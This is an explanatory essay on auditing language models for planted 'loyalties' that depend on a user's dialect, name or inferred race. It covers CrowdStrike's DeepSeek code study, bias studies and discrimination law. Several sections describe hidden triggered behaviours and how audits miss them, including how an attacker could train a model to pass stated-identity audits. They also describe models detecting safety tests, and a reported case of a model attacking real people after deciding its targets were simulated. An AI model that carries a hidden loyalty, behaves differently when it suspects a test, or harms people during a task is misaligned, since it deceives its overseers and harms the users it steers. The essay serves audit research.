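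CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and sent each combination five times, or 30,250 requests per model. A language model graded the code. In the 85 replies CrowdStrike checked, it agreed with a human 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

However, each description of the customer accounts for only 250 of those requests. The 27.2% rate for an industrial control system in Tibet is what 68 vulnerable replies out of 250 would give. The baseline of 19% came from requests that mentioned neither Tibet nor an industrial control system, so either could have raised the rate. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives a figure from CrowdStrike's earlier announcement that helps to separate them: 22.8% for an industrial control system with no mention of Tibet. If both figures come from the same tests,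 mentioning Tibet added 4.4 percentage points. Treating the replies as independent, the standard error of that difference is:

√(0.228 × 0.772 ÷ 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 ÷ 250) ≈ 3.9 percentage points

A gap of 4.4 points could then easily be chance. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet. A pattern across related groups is harder to dismiss than a single figure, but with 121 descriptions, a few would look significant by chance, and the report doesn't mention a correction for this.

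DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. In some of these cases it planned a detailed answer in its reasoning, then replied that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike tested the raw model with no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model itself. But an open refusal is a poor way to sabotage a customer, who will notice it and can switch to another model.

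Insecure code has several possible innocent explanations:

- **A side effect of political training.** CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that may have led the model to associate certain groups with bad things in general.
- **Worse examples to learn from.** TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* mentions the theory that code from some regions is of lower quality. This might explain Tibet, but it works less well for Falun Gong, which isn't a place.
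- **Reluctance to help.** The highest rate in the earlier announcement was 42.1%, for the Islamic State. Most developers would want a model to be unwilling to help that group, and an unwilling model may do careless work.

At least one group tried to replicate CrowdStrike's result and failed, as gersonkroiz describes in the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. The group warned that CrowdStrike had left out many details of the design and that its own members had no background in security, so the failure is a reason to doubt the result but doesn't refute it.

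An audit's result may also depend on which copy of the model is tested. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to several models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but answers from a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. On sensitive American topics, neither copy stood out. The study examined answers, not code, but it shows that two services offering "DeepSeek-R1" can give an auditor different results.

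A year after CrowdStrike's report, the evidence doesn't establish that anyone planted a loyalty, and the size of the effect on code is also uncertain. With a test model, the researchers could have checked the records to see whether a loyalty had been planted.

### The test model nobody has published

No published test model appears to have a loyalty keyed to a user's dialect or name. The nearest ones each lack something:

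| Test model | What the behaviour depends on | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and colleagues' gender models | Nothing about the user, since each model assumes one gender for everybody | Nobody |
| AuditBench's geopolitical loyalty | The topic | Russia |
| AuditBench's contextual optimism | The user's stated employer | Nobody in particular |

The closest match is a loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that depended on evidence of the user's views. Black-box audits found it only when the auditors knew whom it served, and seldom even then.

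A trigger based on dialect could be harder to discover than one based on the user's employer. The most effective tool for contextual optimism worked because the invented users said where they worked, and the agent could copy the sentence. If a loyalty depended on African American English, the same tool might produce user messages with a habitual "be", but none that stated the condition. The agent would have to notice the grammar, realise that it mattered more than the invented user's question, and then write in the dialect itself. In AuditBench, the agent missed a hidden behaviour even though the summaries had described it in plain English.

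## Why do audits that state the user's identity miss this behaviour?

Audits that state the user's identity miss this behaviour when it depends on something the statement leaves out, such as the grammar of a message or a realistic setting. If a loyalty depended only on what the model had inferred about the user, stating the trait would be the surest way to trigger it, but an auditor can't know in advance which kind of loyalty to look for. Nobody has published a test model with a loyalty keyed to dialect or name, so most of the evidence below comes from studies of ordinary bias.

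### Four ways to signal the same race

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million prompts to three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and the fully open OLMo 2 7B. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether somebody had broken the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. Each question appeared once with no cue, and then with cues of four kinds:

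- a first name, in a memory line such as "User name is Tyrone", from one of three published lists
- a label, in a memory line such as "User is a Black male"
- African American English, which replaced the standard English of the question (for race only)
- a past conversation between a chatbot and a Black or white American, from one of two datasets

The researchers compared cues by measuring how much each one changed the answer to every question. If a model said yes 60% of the time without a cue and 70% of the time with Black-sounding names, the names had moved that answer by 10 percentage points. The correlation between two cues' changes across thousands of questions shows whether they moved the same answers in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

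| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names for the same race | 0.99 |
| Two sets of past conversations for the same race | 0.92 |
| Names and labels for the same race | 0.84 |
| Past conversations and other cues for the same race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues for the same race | 0.49 |
| Black and white versions of the same cue | 0.98 |

An auditor can swap one list of names for another and expect nearly the same pattern of answers, but swapping a label for a dialect is much riskier. The way a prompt signalled race affected the answers more than which race it signalled. On average, answers correlated at only 0.66 between two different cues for the same race, compared with 0.98 between the Black and white versions of one cue.

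The high correlations are less impressive than they look, though. Both lists in each comparison subtract the same no-cue answers, which came from a single run of GPT-5.2 and three runs of each open model. Any randomness in those answers enters both lists and pushes the correlation up. Suppose that neither names nor dialect had any effect at all. Each question had a hundred Black-sounding names, so their average would contain almost no noise, while the single dialect version would be as noisy as the no-cue answer. If the variance of that noise is σ², the correlation would be:

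σ² ÷ √(σ² × 2σ²) ≈ 0.71

Two lists of names would correlate at nearly 1 for the same reason, so we can learn little from a correlation of 0.99. But 0.49 is lower than noise alone would produce, so dialect does seem to change the answers in a pattern of its own.

### A bias that changes direction

The choice of cue can also change which group a model appears to favour. In the legal questions, "yes" usually meant that the law was on the user's side. For each cue, Tonneau and colleagues divided GPT-5.2's rate of yes answers for Black users by its rate for white users. The ratio ranged from 0.959 with one cue to 1.024 with another. An auditor who used only the first cue would conclude that GPT-5.2 gives Black users less favourable legal advice, while using only the second would lead to the opposite conclusion.

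GPT-5.2 answered yes to roughly a third of the legal questions, so the ratios correspond to gaps of only about 1.4 percentage points in one direction and 0.8 in the other. But such reversals were common. Across three tasks and three models, eight of the nine combinations had at least two cues with differences in opposite directions, by more than chance would easily explain.

Tonneau and colleagues also found that a single cue led to a different conclusion from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. They describe this as getting the direction of the bias wrong, which is slightly too strong, because these figures include cases where one cue showed no difference and most of the others did. Names rarely led to a different conclusion from the majority. Dialect did in six of the nine combinations and past conversations did in five, so a simpler audit would have been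 least accurate for the cues that most resemble real use.

The experiment has its own limits. The models could answer only with yes, no or a dollar figure, and GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning turned off. The researchers also compared the dialect with standard English, which isn't a specifically white way of writing.

### What the models inferred from each cue

In a separate test, Tonneau and colleagues showed the models the same prompts and asked for the user's race. The instructions told the models to guess even from weak evidence. This table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue for which each model answered "Black":

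| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Name, depending on the list | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% | 0% |
| Past conversation | 0.2% | 0.1–1.7% | 0% |

These numbers are evidence in favour of stated-identity audits. If a loyalty in GPT-5.2 depended on the model inferring that the user was Black, a label stating this would trigger it almost every time, while a question in dialect would trigger it only about one time in ten. Real users would also rarely trigger it, at least in a short conversation.

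OLMo never inferred that a dialect writer was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, up to 8%. The dialect changed its answers without any inference about race that the researchers could detect, which is the shortcut from cue to answer described in the first section. A loyalty that took the same shortcut would respond to the dialect's grammar. An audit that states in standard English that the user is Black could miss this loyalty, because the statement contains none of that grammar.

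The other two models may have used both routes. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it inferred the user was Black rather than white, after adjusting for the cue itself and the prompt's readability. That estimate was significant in the main analysis but not when the researchers re-estimated it for a later check. On the medical and legal questions, its inference about race made almost no difference.

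A profile and a conversation can affect a model differently even when they contain much the same information. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, for each of 1,000 people who had taken it. In one version, the model read a profile listing details such as the person's age, education and occupation. In another, it read an invented conversation based on the same profile.

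The researchers then compared how close the model's answers and the person's own answers were to the typical answers of the person's demographic group. A random member of the group would be closer than the person about 50% of the time. GPT-5.1 was closer for 80.8% of people when it had the profile and for 32.4% when it had the conversation. The profile, unlike the conversation, seems to have made it treat people as typical members of their group. The difference varied a lot between models, and for Qwen2.5-72B the rate only fell from 83.2% to 71.7%.

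### What the label itself does

Stating a user's identity also brings up race or gender as a subject. Developers train their models to be careful with those subjects, so a model might behave better when the prompt mentions them. The result from Hofmann and colleagues fits this idea, since GPT-4 described African Americans in glowing terms but speakers of African American English in hostile ones.

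Other studies suggest that "better" is the wrong word. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues had Claude 2.0 make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about people, such as whether to grant a loan, a visa or an organ transplant. They filled a template for each decision with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, producing 9,450 questions. In a second version, they replaced the race and gender labels with names that suggested a person's race and gender.

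Claude 2.0 treated groups differently both when the prompt stated a trait and when the model had to infer it from a name. It was more likely to say yes to women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and less likely to say yes to people over 60. The advantage for non-white and non-binary people was larger when the trait was stated. Tamkin and colleagues greatly reduced the differences by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal. A sentence about discrimination can therefore change a model's decisions without adding any facts about the applicant, and an identity label might have a weaker effect of the same kind.

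Rozado (2026) found a similar pattern in 20 models, reported in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Each model chose which of two people should get, for example, a promotion or a mortgage. Rozado then swapped the names and gender labels, left the rest of the documents unchanged, and asked again. Any overall preference for women or men therefore had to come from the names and labels, not the candidates' records.

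When being chosen was good for the candidate, the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time with an explicit gender field and 54.1% with names alone. When it was bad, as in a layoff or an eviction, they picked the man 51.3% of the time. With an explicit ethnicity field, they chose white candidates very slightly less often than others for good outcomes, but this gap disappeared with names alone. The order of the candidates mattered about as much as gender, with the models picking the first candidate 57.2% of the time.

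In both studies, then, a label tended to exaggerate a difference that names revealed more faintly, and on ethnicity it produced one that names didn't show at all. That would lead to false alarms more often than misses. But a label's own effect can also cancel a hidden one. Let *b* be the change that the label causes and *h* the change that the loyalty causes:

measured gap = *b* + *h*

If the word "Black" makes a model three points more likely to recommend the cheaper bank, and a weak loyalty makes it three points less likely, the auditor will measure no gap. This could hide only a weak loyalty. If a loyalty made the model recommend the same lender to every Black user, its effect would be too large for a few points to cancel.

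An attacker who expected this kind of audit could also train the model to pass it. The training data would need examples of users who state their race and get sound advice, and of users who only hint at it and get the sales pitch. The loyalty would then switch off when a user stated their race. We can't infer from the evidence on ordinary bias how well this would work.

### Bare prompts and realistic ones

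Most stated-identity audits use short, artificial prompts, and a model that is fair on those can still be biased in a realistic setting. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen CVs and decide whom to interview. The CVs differed only in details that suggested the candidate's race or gender, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With simple prompts, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than two percentage points in all four open models.

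Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real recruiter might include: the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The largest gap in any test was 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

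Small changes to the prompt removed or restored the gap. It disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, and returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this part, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone. The gaps were about the same size after the researchers removed the most obvious possible cause, the language about diversity from Meta's careers page.

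Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, changing the candidate's apparent race or gender reversed the decision, but the model's explanations made sensible remarks about skills and experience and never mentioned race or gender.

The models also reacted to a less direct cue. Karvonen and Marks took CVs without names and added one line about membership of a college's alumni network. For Black candidates it named Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and for white candidates it named Georgetown or Emory. The open models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. This could have been a reaction to the colleges' prestige or location, so the researchers tested whether race was responsible by altering the models' internal activity.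 The procedure had four steps:

1. Run the model on invented texts about Black and white people, and average its activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction *u* that represents race, and scale it to a length of 1.
3. Find *b*, the point halfway between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model reads a real CV, move its activations *v* to that halfway point.

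The last step is:

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) *u*

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is how far the activations lie along the race direction. After the change, this value is *b* for every candidate, whatever the CV suggested about race. The researchers made the same correction for gender.

The correction cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It lowered scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. It also worked on the college CVs, although the invented texts hadn't used colleges as a cue. That suggests the models represented race in a similar way whether they inferred it from a name or a college, and that this representation influenced their decisions. A loyalty that depended on the same representation should respond to several cues, including a label. But the correction requires access to the model's internals, so most outsiders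 couldn't use it.

Karvonen and Marks studied models that are now more than a year old, and their realistic prompts still lacked a full job description. Newer models may react to different details. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to clear a model using one-line questions. Developers have worked on race and gender bias for years, yet a paragraph from a careers page brought it back. They would not have given the same attention to a loyalty to an obscure lender.

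### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found in pre-release testing that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

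*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a test in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to examine transcripts of its automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this appeared to influence a real choice. The rate was 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also detect safety tests.

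A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse. cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no indication of how suspicion changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, which gave it an excuse to behave badly.

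The same investigation found that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An auditor who relied on direct questions would have been reassured by the answers and missed the attacks.

None of these results shows how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects an audit that states the user's race. A bare question about "Bank A" and "Bank B" from a user who announces their race looks more like a test than most messages do. But this might not affect a simple planted loyalty, because a model trained to give a fixed answer to a cue can do so without considering whether it is being tested. Suspicion becomes a problem if the attacker trained the model to hide the loyalty in apparent tests, or if the model is capable enough to work out for itself that it should.

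### How many probes are enough?

Even a good cue will miss a rare behaviour if the auditor doesn't try often enough. Suppose the behaviour appears in a share *q* of the auditor's test questions, or probes, and that the probes are independent. The chance that *n* probes all miss it is:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the behaviour appears in 1% of probes, 300 of them will miss it entirely with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The number of probes needed to keep the risk of a miss at 5% grows quickly as the behaviour gets rarer:

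| Share of probes that trigger the behaviour | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

These numbers assume that the auditor will recognise the behaviour after seeing it once. That is realistic if the model inserts a strange sentence, but not if it recommends one ordinary bank instead of another. In that case the auditor has to compare averages, which takes far more data. Suppose a model normally recommends Bank A half the time, and a loyalty raises this to 51% for one group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs this many probes per group:

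(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 39,200

Even if the model completely reverses its advice on refinancing, averaging over many topics can shrink the effect to a gap this small. An auditor who looked at refinancing separately could see the reversal in a few dozen answers.

The bottom row of the table is the worst case for a stated-identity audit. When the probes never trigger the behaviour, *q* is zero and the chance of missing it is 1, however large *n* is. For example, the 14.8 million prompts in Tonneau and colleagues' study couldn't have revealed a loyalty to a bank, because no answer could name a bank.

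Whether *q* is zero depends on what the loyalty responds to. The next table applies GPT-5.2's rates of inferring race to three hypothetical loyalties, assuming that the question is about the right subject and that each loyalty always acts when its condition holds.

| What the loyalty responds to | Probe with the label "Black" | Probe in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| The model's inference that the user is Black | 99.3% | 9.7% |
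| The dialect itself | 0% | 100% |
| The model's inference, unless the user has stated their race | 0% | 9.7% |

One labelled probe would almost certainly trigger the first loyalty, but even a million would never trigger the other two. Thirty different questions in dialect would miss the first or third loyalty only about 5% of the time, if the 9.7% applies to each question independently. In practice, some questions may always lead the model to infer race and others never, so repeating the same question thirty times could be useless.

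These rates are uncertain because they come from asking GPT-5.2 to name the user's race. The model may represent a trait internally without naming it, in which case dialect probes would be more effective than the table suggests.

### What stating the trait is good for

Stated-identity audits are easy to run and repeat, so an auditor can put the same questions to a later model and compare the results. A label also changes little else in the prompt, which makes the cause of any difference clearer. A dialect test takes more work. Tonneau and colleagues had a native speaker check 546 pieces of translated text, although only two needed correcting.

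Audits that state the user's identity do detect some differences in treatment. Rozado found a preference for women in most of the 20 models by swapping labels. In AuditBench, the automated auditor discovered the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers by claiming to be one. If a developer or an attacker has crudely tied a behaviour to a named group, a stated-identity audit is the quickest way to find out, and a clear positive result doesn't need confirming with a dialect test.

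A negative result is much weaker evidence. It makes the first kind of loyalty in the table unlikely, at least on the subjects tested, but doesn't change how likely the other two are. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that people really use and reporting each result separately, because an average across cues could hide one whose result differs from the rest.

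## How does discrimination law treat proxies and inferred traits?

American and European courts can treat a close stand-in for a protected trait as the trait itself, and they can hold a decision-maker liable for acting on a guess about someone's traits. Anyone who planted a loyalty that steered apparently Black users towards one lender's overpriced mortgages would probably break the law, even if the model never mentioned race. But discrimination law protects only certain traits, and only in certain settings, so a loyalty that softened the news for users who seemed conservative might not break it.

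### Treatment and impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race, sex or religion, and a plaintiff has to show that the trait motivated the decision. *Disparate impact* means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, even if nobody intended the harm.

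The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case about a power plant in North Carolina. Willie Griggs and twelve other Black employees challenged Duke Power's use of high school diplomas and intelligence tests as job requirements (Martin, *Griggs v. Duke Power*). The tests weren't designed to measure ability to do a particular job at the plant, and they kept a disproportionate number of African Americans out of better-paid positions (North Carolina African American Heritage Commission, *Griggs v. Duke Power*). The Court cited 1960 census figures showing that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. It ruled unanimously that employers could use such tests only if the tests reasonably measured job performance.

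Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, describe how a disparate-impact case now works:

1. The plaintiff shows that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The defendant must then show that the practice serves a legitimate purpose and that the business needs it.
3. Even if the defendant succeeds, it can still lose if a less discriminatory practice would have served the same purpose.

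In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. Courts also recognise it in housing, but Prince and Schwarcz note that state insurance laws generally don't.

### When a close proxy counts as the trait

A rule that never mentions race can still be disparate treatment. The classic example is redlining. After laws barred American banks and insurers from considering race, many of them refused to serve neighbourhoods where most residents were Black. The companies chose address as a proxy because it tracked race.

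Basing a decision on something that correlates with a protected trait doesn't necessarily count as discrimination. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a man shortly before he qualified for his pension. Older workers tend to have served longer, but the Supreme Court held that years of service and age are distinct, so firing someone to avoid paying a pension isn't in itself age discrimination. It would be if the employer targeted people close to a pension because it assumed they were likely to be old.

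The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, developed this idea in *Pac. Shores Properties v. City of Newport Beach* (2013). The Californian city wanted fewer group homes for people recovering from addiction, whom federal law protects as disabled. Its 2008 ordinance redefined a household so that most group homes no longer qualified, without singling out disabled people by name. This kept new homes out of most residential areas and forced existing ones to apply for permits. A council member told residents that an outright ban risked losing in court, and asked them to "judge us by our actual results". A city official predicted the number of beds would fall by 40%.

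A lower court had dismissed the homes' disparate treatment claims because the homes couldn't point to anyone in a similar position whom the city had treated better. The Ninth Circuit reversed and let the claims proceed. It held that a city still discriminates against its real target when it harms other people as well.

The judges described two versions of this behaviour, which they said differ only in degree:

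- **Proxy discrimination.** The rule uses a criterion that almost exclusively picks out the disfavoured group. Grey hair, for example, is a proxy for age. A court can treat such a rule as if it named the group.
- **Overdiscrimination.** The rule uses a looser criterion, and its makers accept that some outsiders will suffer too. The plaintiff then needs evidence of intent, such as a stark statistical pattern, a suspicious sequence of events, or records of what the decision-makers said.

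In *Davis v. Guam* (2019), the same court held that a proxy for race doesn't have to match the racial group exactly. Guam, an American island territory, planned a vote on its political future and restricted it to "Native Inhabitants of Guam", defined as people who became American citizens under a 1950 statute and their descendants. Earlier versions of the law had used the word "Chamorro", the name of the island's indigenous people. The court ruled that the new definition was a proxy for race. Census figures suggested that 98.6% of the people who gained citizenship under the statute were Chamorro.

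Neither judgment sets a minimum for how closely a proxy must match race in other cases, so it's hard to say whether African American English would count as a close proxy. Many Black Americans don't write in it, and some people who do aren't Black. The closeness of the match would matter much less if there were evidence that someone chose the dialect to reach Black users.

The close-proxy cases also have limited reach. *Davis v. Guam* concerned the constitutional ban on racial restrictions on voting, and the judges declined to decide whether ancestry can be a proxy for race in other contexts. Five judges dissented when the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *Pac. Shores Properties v. City of Newport Beach* (2014), accusing their colleagues of inventing "an entirely unprecedented theory" of government discrimination. The Supreme Court declined to take the case that November, according to SCOTUSblog's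 *City of Newport Beach, California v. Pacific Shores Properties, LLC*. The denial left the ruling binding in the western states but did not endorse its reasoning.

### Acting on a suspicion

A loyalty that depends on the model's guess about race doesn't need a close proxy, because race itself is the condition. It is harder to say whether acting on a guess is enough to count as discrimination, a question the Supreme Court came close to answering in a 2015 case about a headscarf.

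Samantha Elauf wore a headscarf to a job interview with the clothing chain Abercrombie & Fitch. She didn't mention her religion and nobody asked, but the interviewer assumed she was Muslim. The company rejected her because the scarf broke its dress code. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Abercrombie & Fitch Stores, Inc*, a lower court sided with the company, ruling that an employer had to actually know that an applicant needed a religious exception.

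The Supreme Court disagreed. Ogletree Deakins' *Supreme Court Rules Employer's Motive, Not Knowledge, Decides Disparate Treatment Claims* quotes the Court as saying that Title VII "prohibits certain motives, regardless of the state of the actor's knowledge." An employer who rejects someone to avoid making a religious exception may break the law even if the employer only suspects, without confirmation, that the person would need one. Knowing about the need doesn't break the law if the employer rejects the applicant for another reason.

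The same distinction is useful for language models. Finding the user's gender with a probe does not by itself prove that a model discriminates, just as showing that an employer knew an applicant's religion does not prove that the employer did.

The Court did not decide what happens when an employer doesn't suspect that a practice is religious. A model that goes straight from cue to answer, without inferring anything about the user, resembles that employer. But for a planted loyalty, the relevant motive belongs to the person who planted it. Someone who trains a model to react to a dialect because Black people use it has a racial motive, whatever the model infers.

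Elauf was in fact Muslim, but a year later the Court considered a case in which the employer had guessed wrong. Jeffrey Heffernan, a police officer in Paterson, New Jersey, picked up a campaign sign for his bedridden mother, and his superiors demoted him because they thought he supported the candidate. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), the Court held that he could sue even though he had taken no part in the campaign. But his case rested on the First Amendment, which restricts governments, not private companies. Federal disability law expressly protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled, but lower courts have disagreed about whether Title VII covers mistaken guesses.

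### A postcode that predicts risk for two reasons

Prince and Schwarcz prefer a narrower definition of proxy discrimination. A neutral practice qualifies only if it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it does so. The decision-maker doesn't need to know about this connection.

In their example, an AI model at a life insurance company charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for genetic variants that raise cancer risk. Membership is a proxy for genetic risk, because it would probably stop predicting claims if the model already knew each person's genes. It probably isn't a proxy for race, even though the higher price mostly affects Black customers, because membership would predict claims just as well if the model knew everyone's race.

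The definition gets harder to apply when a feature is useful for more than one reason. Suppose the law bars a home insurer from using age, and the insurer sets prices by postcode instead. Average claims are higher in Riverside than in Hilltop because Riverside floods, which adds $100 a year per household. Riverside's householders are also older: 60% are over 65, compared with 20% in Hilltop. If an older householder costs the insurer $150 more a year in either place, the gap between the two postcodes is:

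$100 + $150 × (0.60 − 0.20) = $160

In a model that included age, postcode would account for only $100. The other $60 comes from using postcode as a stand-in for age. Postcode therefore meets the definition of a proxy, even though most of its predictive power comes from the river.

Prince and Schwarcz describe a method that the economists Pope and Sydnor proposed in 2011 for removing only the $60. The insurer first estimates the model with age included, so that the postcode estimate reflects only flooding. It then sets prices as if every household had the average age profile. If the two postcodes have equal numbers of households, 40% of all householders are over 65, so everyone pays an extra $60 for age (40% of $150). Riverside households pay $100 more than Hilltop households, and the insurer collects the same total.

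The method requires the insurer to collect the information it isn't allowed to use in pricing. Prince and Schwarcz also warn that a company might learn from the exercise how profitable deliberate discrimination would be. They think legal challenges are possible too, because the correction takes account of a protected trait.

The definition doesn't set a threshold either. If the river accounted for $159 of the $160, postcode would still technically be a proxy for age. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on proxying as courts learn more about how much power different variables have.

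Whether a planted loyalty fits the definition depends on what the principal wants. If a politician's allies want to discourage Black people from voting, dialect is useful to them only because it tracks race. A lender might want customers who are unlikely to compare offers, whatever their race, and find that dialect predicts this. Dialect would then be a proxy for race only if its predictive power came at least partly from race, rather than entirely from something else, such as income.

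Removing the obvious proxies wouldn't solve the problem. Prince and Schwarcz argue that when a protected trait is useful for prediction and nothing else captures the same information, a capable AI system will inevitably find less obvious substitutes for it. They generally regard this as unintentional, unless a person builds in a discriminatory aim or knows what the system is doing and keeps using it. A planted loyalty keyed to race falls under that exception, but the person who planted it may not be the company that runs the chatbot.

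### Europe and the United Kingdom

European law similarly distinguishes *direct discrimination*, which is less favourable treatment because of a protected trait, from *indirect discrimination*, where a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. A defendant can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination has no such defence, with few exceptions, mainly for age. If a court treats a proxy as the trait itself, a company therefore usually can't justify using it.

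The British case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) involved an exact proxy for sex. The council let people of state pension age swim for free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so Peter James had to pay 75p while his wife got in free, though both were 61. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council's motive was only to help pensioners.

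The leading European case concerns electricity meters. In a mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, the company CHEZ had mounted its meters on pylons six or seven metres above the ground, where customers couldn't easily read them. In other districts, it mounted them at about 1.7 metres. CHEZ said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and wasn't Roma, complained of ethnic discrimination.

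The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2015 (case C-83/14) that Nikolova could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. The practice would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons connected with the ethnicity of most people in the district. The judges left the Bulgarian court to decide this but pointed to relevant evidence. For example, CHEZ had said in other proceedings that Roma people were mainly responsible for the tampering, and it had produced no evidence of tampering in the district.

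A white user who writes in African American English and gets the lender's sales pitch would be in much the same position as Nikolova. The loyalty targets a group they don't belong to, but they suffer the same harm as its members.

British law also covers discrimination based on a mistaken belief about someone. The Equality Act 2010 bans less favourable treatment "because of a protected characteristic", without requiring the victim to have it. Lisa Coffey, a police officer with slight hearing loss, applied to transfer to the Norfolk force, but a senior officer rejected her, fearing that she would end up on restricted duties. Her hearing loss wasn't legally a disability, but the Court of Appeal upheld her claim in 2019 because the senior officer had treated her as someone who was, or would become, disabled.

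European privacy law covers some inferences that discrimination law doesn't. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing data that reveals a person's ethnicity, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, including their partner's name, for publication online. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that a partner's name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation, so publishing it counts as processing sensitive data.

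A chatbot that stored the note "probably votes conservative" after a few conversations about taxes would very likely be processing sensitive data too. It is less clear whether the same rule applies to a guess that exists only in the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. Wealth, age and sex aren't on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so only the ordinary rules on personal data apply to inferring them.

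### The American retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025, the US federal government has been pulling back from enforcing disparate-impact liability. On 23 April that year, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order aims to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

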